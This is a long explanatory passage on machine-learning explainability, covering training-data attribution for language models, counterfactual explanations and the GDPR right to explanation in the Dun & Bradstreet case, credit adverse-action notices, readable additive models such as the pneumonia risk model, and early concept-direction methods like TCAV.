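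The researchers could not check any of this by retraining. They compared EK-FAC with the PBRF on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, where EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method. They did not test how well the PBRF reflects real training. The formula cannot represent learning in which several layers must change together, so the word-order result may partly be an artifact of the estimates. The calculation left out the attention layers, and the search covered only a fraction of the training text. Many of the answers came from a larger assistant with further training on human preferences, while the analysis covered only smaller models without that training.

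### Later tests

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour, a problem that a better approximation would not remove.

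*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining data did not check whether highly ranked examples had the property thought to explain the behaviour. In its own controlled tests, the top examples were relevant on average but did not always have that property, and the results varied with the model's size, the behaviour and the version of the method. It is therefore risky to base an explanation on a few striking passages. Passages without the property may still have influenced the model, just as images of dogs helped Inception to recognise a fish.

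Experiments on the training data provide more direct evidence. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces particular units inside a language model back to training examples, then changes the training data to test whether those examples affect how the model's internal mechanisms form.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from the model's output and briefly train the model towards and away from it. They then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. Working backwards from the output is reasonable because the influence formula gives the same score if the output and the training text swap places, provided that it measures both by their loss. They report better results than earlier methods on influence metrics, but describe finding the most influential training data as an open problem.

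*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution by whether it improves decisions about what to train on. It also notes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next. An attribution method that helps choose training data would therefore be useful, but its success would not directly confirm its explanation of a single output.

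### Matching text

A simpler tool searches the training text for the same words as the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Looking up a phrase is then like using a dictionary, and takes only about 40 comparisons for a trillion positions. The tool finds the longest exact matches and ranks the documents that contain them by BM25, a standard measure of shared words.

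Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name breaks a match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, which may settle a question about copying, but it does not show that the matching page influenced the output. If thousands of pages state that George Washington was the first president, removing the matching page would probably change nothing. A search for matches can also miss influential text, such as the desert story, which shares few words with the answer it apparently influenced. The search does not use the model's parameters, so two models with the same training data and the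 same output would get the same matches even if they had learned to produce that output in different ways.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, which matches words, does better than gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and worse on others. Its better scores may arise because some benchmarks count the passage that states a fact as the correct answer, which favours shared words whether or not that passage changed the model. On the paper's own benchmark, which keeps the training procedure fixed and varies one property of the text at a time, redundant passages and distracting ones both make attribution less accurate.

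## Counterfactual explanations and a refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, wanted to know how the agency had reached its result. The agency told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

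Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the decision, but the agency said the details were a trade secret. It lost in court in 2019 and still disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city considered the agency's explanation sufficient, so she went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

An expert advised that court on what the agency would have to disclose. This included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court how much of this the law required.

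### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used, and the agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex. It must also explain why the score it sent her differed from the result that led to the refusal.

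An explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. The word "actually" requires the explanation to be close to faithful, but the most complete faithful explanation would not be intelligible.

The Court suggested that, to meet both demands, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this kind of explanation or say that it would always be sufficient. It said the right to an explanation is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, so an explanation that doesn't help with either may not be sufficient.

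The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person requesting access and decides how much that person may see. The authority or court can therefore examine a formula that CK never receives.

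### The nearest input with another outcome

Explanations of the kind the Court suggested are called counterfactual explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them with the GDPR in mind, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). An example is "If your debt had been 7,000 instead of 9,000, the bank would have approved the loan." Feature attributions divide up the existing score, so they don't show what change would be enough to change the decision.

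The method looks for an input that is as close as possible to the original but has the desired output. With *b* for the black box, *x* for the original input and *y*′ for the desired output, it chooses the input *x*′ that minimises

λ × (*b*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the target, and the second penalises distance from the original. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. Wachter and colleagues measured distance by

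*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, which measures how much that feature typically varies. Suppose five customers owe 2,000, 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and 60,000. The median debt is 8,000, and the distances from it are 6,000, 3,000, 0, 5,000 and 52,000. The median of these distances, 5,000, is the MAD. The MAD would still be 5,000 if the last customer owed 600,000, so one extreme case doesn't distort the scale.

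The bank's refused applicant earns 2,400 a month and owes 9,000. If only these two features can change, the bank's formula becomes

score = 450 + 0.05 × income − 0.01 × debt

She scores 480 and needs 500. Suppose the MAD is 800 for income and 5,000 for debt.

| Change | Distance | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls by 2,000 | 0.40 | 500 |
| Debt falls by 1,000 and income rises by 200 | 0.45 | 500 |
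| Income rises by 400 | 0.50 | 500 |

The nearest counterfactual is to owe 7,000. Without dividing by the MAD, the nearest would be to earn 2,800, because 400 is less than 2,000. If the distance squared each term instead of taking its absolute value, the best answer would be to earn about 156 more and owe about 1,220 less. Squaring tends to spread the change over many features, whereas absolute values favour changes to only a few, which are easier to explain.

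The size of λ determines how close the search gets to the target. At λ = 0.001, it stops at a debt of 8,000 and a score of 490, because getting nearer to 500 would add more to the distance than it would subtract from the first term. The score reaches 499 at λ = 0.01 and 499.99 at λ = 1. The bank would still refuse her at 499.99, so the search should aim slightly above 500 or check the final decision.

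A neural network has no such simple formula, so the search usually follows the gradient and may reach different answers from different starting points. With images, the nearest input may differ so little from the original that people cannot see the change, which makes it useless as an explanation.

### Many answers

The search gives one answer, but many others are also true. When all four of the applicant's features can change, any of these would have been enough on its own:

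| Feature | Actual value | Value that would have been enough | Can she change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 9,000 | 7,000 | Yes, if she can afford to |
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 2,800 | Perhaps |
| Years in job | 1 | 3 | Only by waiting two years |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | No, unless the record is wrong |

The bank can choose which of these to tell her, and a bank that didn't want to discuss its records could always choose debt. One remedy is to give several counterfactuals that differ from one another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for a whole set at once and reward diversity. For two counterfactuals at a distance *d* from each other, their diversity score is

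1 − 1 / (1 + *d*)²

The debt and income counterfactuals are 0.9 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.72. Debts of 7,000 and 6,900 are only 0.02 apart, so offering both would give a diversity of 0.04. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) points out that not all methods that produce a set of counterfactuals guarantee that each one changes the outcome. As with a small λ, the search may accept a missed target in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

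Several counterfactuals also reveal more about the model. From the first two rows, the applicant can work out that the bank weights a unit of income five times as heavily as a unit of debt. If a bank's formula is simple, a diverse set of counterfactuals may therefore reveal part of the trade secret.

Another remedy is to limit which features the search may change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing features she controls. Its method for linear models finds the easiest such change or proves that none exists. Suppose another applicant earns 1,600, owes 2,000, has one year in her job and has missed three payments. She scores 450. If debt is the only feature she can change, paying it all off would raise her score only to 470, so she has no recourse.

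These limits make the advice more practical but can make it harder to contest a decision. If one of the two missed payments is a mistake in the bank's records, the applicant needs to know that missed payments counted against her. A search that treats them as fixed will advise her to reduce her debt, and she may never find the mistake. Similarly, if the model used her age unlawfully and the search held age fixed, she might never find out. The bank would therefore need to tell her which fixed features lowered her score, as well as what she could change.

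People also act on explanations in ways other than changing the input. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers and catalogued 60 actions they would take based on information about an AI system, such as calling a pharmacist or discussing a decision with another teacher. The interviewees use such systems at work, so their answers don't show what a refused customer like CK would do.

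### When one change causes another

The statement "with an income of 2,800 you would have scored 500" is true of the bank's formula if everything else stays the same. But if the applicant earns the extra 400 by changing jobs, her years in the job fall from one to zero. She then scores 490, and the bank refuses her again. In a new job she would need to earn 3,000.

A smaller change can also be enough when one feature affects another. Suppose she gets a raise of 200 a month in her present job and spends all of it on her debt for five months. Her debt falls by 1,000. She gains 10 points from the raise and 10 from the lower debt, and reaches 500. The counterfactual that changed only her income required a raise twice as large.

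As a remedy, *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2021) proposes searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest input. The method needs a causal model with an equation for how each feature depends on its causes and on the person's particular circumstances. It estimates those circumstances from her current data, changes the features she acts on, and recalculates everything that depends on them. The black box then scores the result.

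But banks rarely know these equations, and training data alone usually can't determine them. If a bank assumes that every applicant will use a raise to pay down debt, it will give bad advice to those who need it for rent.

### When the model changes

The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary between refusal and approval, so after a small change to the model, meeting it may no longer lead to approval. Suppose the bank retrains its model while the applicant is paying off her debt. The new model still gives her old data 480 points, but it subtracts 0.008 points for each unit of debt instead of 0.01. When she returns owing 7,000, she scores 496 and is refused again.

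One solution is to look for a counterfactual that still works if the model changes within certain limits, as Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) do in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*. If the bank expects a retrained model to score her present data at 480 again and to subtract between 0.008 and 0.012 points per unit of debt, it should advise her to pay off 2,500. That is 500 more than the present model requires, and this advice still fails if the bank raises the pass mark.

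A similar method finds a whole region of inputs with the desired outcome and describes it as a range for each feature. For the loan applicant, one such region is an income of 2,300 to 2,500 and a debt of 5,500 to 6,500. The worst combination, an income of 2,300 and a debt of 6,500, scores exactly 500, so every other combination in the region also passes. The applicant doesn't have to hit an exact number. But at her present income, a debt of up to 7,000 would also pass, so the ranges are stricter than necessary.

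### Single values and ranges compared

Researchers have proposed many ways to compute counterfactuals but have seldom tested them on people. Röber and colleagues cite a finding that only 7% of papers proposing such methods included a user evaluation. Their own online experiment compared single-value counterfactuals with interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature.

The 236 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from an AI model. The model was a random forest with ten features, such as living area and year of construction, trained on synthetic data modelled on the real market. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive no explanation, SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would lower the model's predicted price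 by 50,000. These changes could not involve the postcode, energy rating or monument status.

The experiment had three parts:

| Part | Trials | What participants saw | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | House, model's prediction and explanation, if any | Estimate the true price |
| 2 | 20 | House only | Estimate the true price and the model's prediction |
| 3 | 30 | House only, with three features hidden in half the trials | Choose whether the model or they themselves should estimate the price |

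In the first part, the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation, by 0.164 on the study's standardised scale. The advantage over no explanation was 0.123 for single-value counterfactuals (*p* = 0.079) and 0.097 for SHAP values (*p* = 0.163), neither of which was significant. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant either, so the data don't establish that intervals work better than single values, although the abstract describes intervals as clearly superior to the other explanations.

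In the second part's forward simulation test, no group did significantly better than another. This weakens the claim that intervals improved understanding of the model. Participants in the first part could see the model's prediction, so the interval group may have made smaller errors just by staying closer to it.

In the third part, the interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when all the features were visible. Röber and colleagues interpret this as greater trust. Trusting the model was often sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. However, the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether intervals would also make people trust a bad model. Participants also didn't have to act on a counterfactual, as the refused loan applicant would.

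### The right to an explanation in Europe

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score. An agency can therefore owe an explanation even when a phone company or bank makes the final refusal.

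As Agence Europe reported in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*, the EU Court of Justice ruled in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request for access to personal data if the requester's only purpose is to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. Someone who wants to understand and contest the refusal of a phone contract has a different purpose.

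Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a further right when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant whose loan officer made the final choice after seeing a score. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

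It is less clear when people can use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act shortly before that date, neither changed nor postponed Article 86. But it did delay the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. The right already exists in law, but a bank could argue that it covers no systems until then because none are legally classified as high-risk.

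Another amendment may exclude many existing systems for longer. If a high-risk system is already in use before the high-risk rules take effect, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep using an old, unchanged scoring model without owing explanations under Article 86. Its customers would still have their rights under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

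### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. But the lender doesn't have to say what change would have led to approval, so "too many missed payments" can be a sufficient reason even if the lender doesn't say how many would have been acceptable.

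The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to use a scoring system to choose the reasons for a refusal. A lender can list the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who barely passed, or below the average for all applicants. Both methods are feature attributions, but their baselines differ, so they can produce different notices. Suppose people who barely passed at the bank average an income of 2,200, a debt of 10,000, five years in the job and two missed payments, while all applicants average an income of 3,000, a debt of 5,000, five years in the job and no missed payments.

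| Factor | Points below people who just passed | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 30 |
| Debt | None | 40 |
| Years in job | 40 | 40 |
| Missed payments | None | 120 |

The first method gives only one reason, her short time in the job, while the second ranks missed payments first. An applicant whose record wrongly showed a missed payment would probably discover the error only from the second notice.

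The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use an algorithm too complex to explain. The circular is guidance, which is much easier to withdraw than a regulation, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

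## The pneumonia model that doctors could read

A lender that must give reasons for a refusal could use a scoring model simple enough to read and take the reasons directly from it. The best-known case for doing this comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients.

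The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Another program learned readable rules from the data, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used this rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthma patients home without the care they needed.

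The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. If pregnant women also received extra care, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could change that weight by hand.

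### One curve per feature

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model. In logistic regression, every extra year of age adds the same amount to the score. An additive model replaces this straight line with a curve for each feature, and the version used here also includes some pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

β₀ is a baseline, *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*, and *f*ⱼₖ is a surface for features *j* and *k*, which software can draw as a heat map. Age and cancer show why pairs are useful. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Two separate curves can't represent this.

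The program that fits the curves starts with all of them flat. It takes one feature, such as age, and fits a small decision tree that uses only age to predict the model's remaining errors. It adds the tree's output to the age curve, then repeats this for each of the other features, cycling through them all many times. Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for age add up to one curve. Correcting errors step by step is called boosting, and *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2018) describes a model fitted this way as an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Caruana and colleagues repeated the process on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation between the resulting curves to compute error bars.

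The program then ranks all pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain. The pneumonia data had 46 features and therefore 1,035 pairs. Cross-validation, which tests each choice on patients left out of the fitting, selected 10 pairs, so the final model had 56 terms.

The researchers trained the pneumonia model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features for each of almost 200,000 patients.

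| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and about as well as boosted trees on readmission. The table has no row for neural networks. According to Caruana and colleagues, the networks from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them at about 0.86, roughly the same as the readable model two decades later.

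### Correcting one patient's score

The score is in log odds, and the probability of death is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). One extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7.

This example uses an invented patient who is 82 years old and has asthma and a fever of 41.6 °C. The baseline and the points for age and temperature follow the paper's description of its model, but the other points are invented.

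| Term | Patient's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 |
| Age | 82 | +0.20 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.40 |
| Age and respiration rate | 82, and 30 breaths a minute | +0.10 |
| The other 52 terms | | −0.10 |
| Total | | −1.40 |

A score of −1.40 corresponds to a 20% risk of death. A doctor who notices that asthma subtracts points can set its curve to zero, which raises the score to −1.00 and the risk to 27%. She can instead redraw the curve so that asthma adds 0.40 points, which raises the risk to 35%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 25%, it would admit this patient after either correction.

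The model adds up these points directly, so there is no need to test separately whether they are faithful to it. Unlike a SHAP value, the curve also shows the doctor how many points the model assigns at nearby ages. The points rise to +0.35 by age 86.

She has to rely on medical knowledge to decide how high to draw the asthma curve, because most of the asthma patients in the data had received intensive care. She can't confirm the correction by testing the model on held-out patients, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same care. The corrected model would probably predict their deaths slightly less well.

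Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana's team suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive treatment, but had not confirmed it.

The readmission model is harder to inspect because it has 4,456 terms. For each patient, the researchers showed only the six terms that added most to the risk. Those six contributions are exact, but the list omits the other 4,450 terms.

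### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use readable models for decisions that seriously affect people's lives, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the black box. Nobody would need the black box if the second model always matched it; otherwise, some explanations are wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

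A stand-in model can also match a black box's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of the criminal risk score COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a stand-in could use race to imitate a score based only on those two. This criticism doesn't refute the difference in error rates that ProPublica also reported.

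The argument is strongest against explanations that approximate a whole model. A narrower explanation, such as "with a debt of 7,000 the bank would have approved the loan", can be exactly true without replacing the model. Rudin objects to these counterfactuals for a different reason. The most useful one gives the change that is easiest for the applicant to make, and the lender rarely knows how hard each change would be for her.

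Her other main claim is that a readable model need not be less accurate. She limits this mostly to tables of data with meaningful features, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model that predicted defaults as well as a black box, and it won a prize.

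### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida.

| Rule, applied in order | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Male and aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
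| Everyone else | No arrest |

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are many possible lists, but for this dataset CORELS found the best one in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error on the Florida data. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

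The comparison is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. Her example therefore shows that a secret formula did no better than three public rules. For the broader claim, she cites other studies of recidivism in which standard machine learning and readable models were about equally accurate.

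The rules can be unfair even though they are published. They predict that a 19-year-old man with no previous offences will be arrested again, and that a 21-year-old with the same record won't be. But a defence lawyer can see that the rules treat the two differently and object to it.

### Many equally accurate models

Rudin also gives a reason why simple, accurate models should often exist. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose error is within a small margin ε of the best one's. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model.

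*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a more exact version. Suppose every complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ. If we place as many balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set, with their centres at least 2δ apart, each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls.

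The conclusion assumes that simple models can come close to complex ones, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. Noise makes a large Rashomon set more likely, because many models do about equally well when outcomes are partly random. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. Identifying a bird's species from a clear photograph is one such problem, unlike predicting an arrest years ahead, which is very noisy.

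A large set also creates a problem for the people being judged. Two models that are each right about 65 of 100 defendants can disagree about as many as 70 of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in Rudin's example. A court that picks the three rules because they are easy to read is also choosing which defendants to treat as dangerous, and an equally accurate model might flag different people.

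### Recent comparisons

Large comparisons on tabular data now allow a better test of the claimed trade-off. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 models, including the EBM, on 51 datasets hand-picked from more than 1,000. The top four models in the main ranking were all black boxes: the neural networks TabM and RealMLP, and the boosted-tree models LightGBM and CatBoost. The ranking depends on how often each model beats the others, not by how much, so the EBM could rank lower and still be almost as accurate.

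*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with pairs of features on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th of 29 at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at classification. However, it uses every pair, which on the pneumonia data would mean 1,035 surfaces instead of 10. Its ranks are therefore weak evidence of how well a model that doctors could read would perform.

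The same researchers trained the models without certain regions of the data, then tested them on those regions. The additive model's R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) fell less than that of boosted trees on 18 of 22 datasets. The average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of it, and the median was about 0.12. A readable model may therefore do better when new cases differ from the training data, as patients at another hospital would.

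Meanwhile, the best black boxes have improved. In its developers' ranking, *TabPFN-3* (2026), a pretrained neural network, scores 156 points more with default settings than a tuned version of RealMLP, one of the top three models in the main 2025 TabArena ranking. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would win about 71% of their direct comparisons. The developers' ranking also counts wins regardless of their size.

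Black boxes still lead these rankings, but Rudin claims only that the trade-off isn't inevitable, and there was hardly any on the pneumonia data. She proposes a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Somebody would have to decide how small a difference counts as equal. Her weaker proposal avoids this question by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

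### Misleading curves

A doctor can follow every step of an additive model's calculation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The asthma curve correctly shows what the model does, but someone who read it as a fact about asthma would send high-risk patients home. Doctors caught this mistake because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. They would be less likely to notice an error in how the model combines two blood test results. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use readable models well.

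A curve can also have a shape where there are no data. In the pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the model still draws a curve there. Dimitriadis and colleagues also found steep rises and falls in such empty regions, and they plot the number of cases beside each curve so readers can see which regions are empty.

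Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by EBMs can be too irregular for experts to check against what they know, and restricts each one to a single smooth hump. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as an additive model without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs, so making an already readable model easier to read lost a little accuracy.

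Correlated features cause a deeper problem. Suppose a hospital's 1995 records contain both age and year of birth, and the true risk rises by 0.02 points per year of age. One model could add 0.02 points per year of age and ignore the year of birth. Another could subtract 0.01 points per year of age and 0.03 points for each later year of birth. Someone a year older was born a year earlier, so the second model also adds 0.02 points in total. Both models give every patient the same score, but the second one's age curve makes growing older look protective.

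*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) calls this problem concurvity when it involves curves instead of straight lines. Real features are rarely related so exactly, but they can come close. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission, the four largest terms were the total number of inpatient stays and the numbers in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. These counts overlap, so the data only weakly determine how the points are divided among them. Correlation also makes corrections less reliable. If the curve for wheezing has captured part of the asthma pattern, setting the asthma curve to zero will leave that part in place.

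*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared several methods of fitting GAMs on ten datasets, including pneumonia and COMPAS data, and found that they revealed different patterns. For reasons like this, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urge caution in calling these models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

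Rudin sees an advantage in this instability, because when many models are equally accurate, experts can choose the one that makes the most sense to them. But the asthma rule was useful because it contradicted what doctors expected, and experts who pick the curves that match their beliefs may never see such a warning.

### Images and text

Additive models need features that mean something on their own. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless, because the same pixel may show a beak in one photograph and the sky in another. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the more general point that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features.

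For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of images it selected during training. To identify a sparrow, it measures how similar the bird's head, throat and feathers are to those of sparrows in the training images, and adds up the weighted similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. The user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the layers of an ordinary neural network compute the similarity, so the user can't see why two parts count as alike.

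Individual words have meanings, but a model needs a term for a pair of words to capture "not boring", and the meaning of a paragraph depends on much larger combinations. Rudin's paper proposes no comparable design for text.

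## Features and circuits inside a language model

An analyst can apply feature attribution to a language model, as to any other black box. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". An attribution would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". But the model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so it can't receive a score, and the other words could have the same scores in both cases.

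Longer computations are harder to explain. A language model passes its input through many layers to produce one token, then adds that token to the input and starts again. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the steps between input and output. Researchers look for internal features, which are patterns of activity that match a concept, and for circuits, which are the connections through which features produce an output.

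### Directions for concepts

An early method of this kind was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced for image classifiers. It treats the activity of a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. To test a concept, the analyst collects pictures that show it and pictures that don't, records the layer's activity for each, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept's direction *v* is perpendicular to the boundary between them. For each photograph, TCAV then calculates

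sensitivity = ∇*S* · *v*

where ∇*S* is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activity.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises doctors. A user may want to know whether the concept "woman" affects its predictions, but no single pixel corresponds to that concept. Suppose a layer of the classifier has two units, the direction for "woman" in that layer is (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient of the doctor score for one photograph is (−0.5, 0.2). The sensitivity is the dot product of the two, −0.4 + 0.12 = −0.28, so moving the layer's activity slightly towards "woman" would lower the doctor score. The TCAV score is the share of doctor photographs with a positive sensitivity. The analyst also computes scores for random sets of pictures and tests whether the concept's score differs significantly from theirs.

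TCAV still relies on a gradient, so it describes only the effects of small changes. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes adversarial attacks that can manipulate the results of tools like TCAV. The original TCAV paper left open how to find concepts automatically.

### Separating mixed meanings

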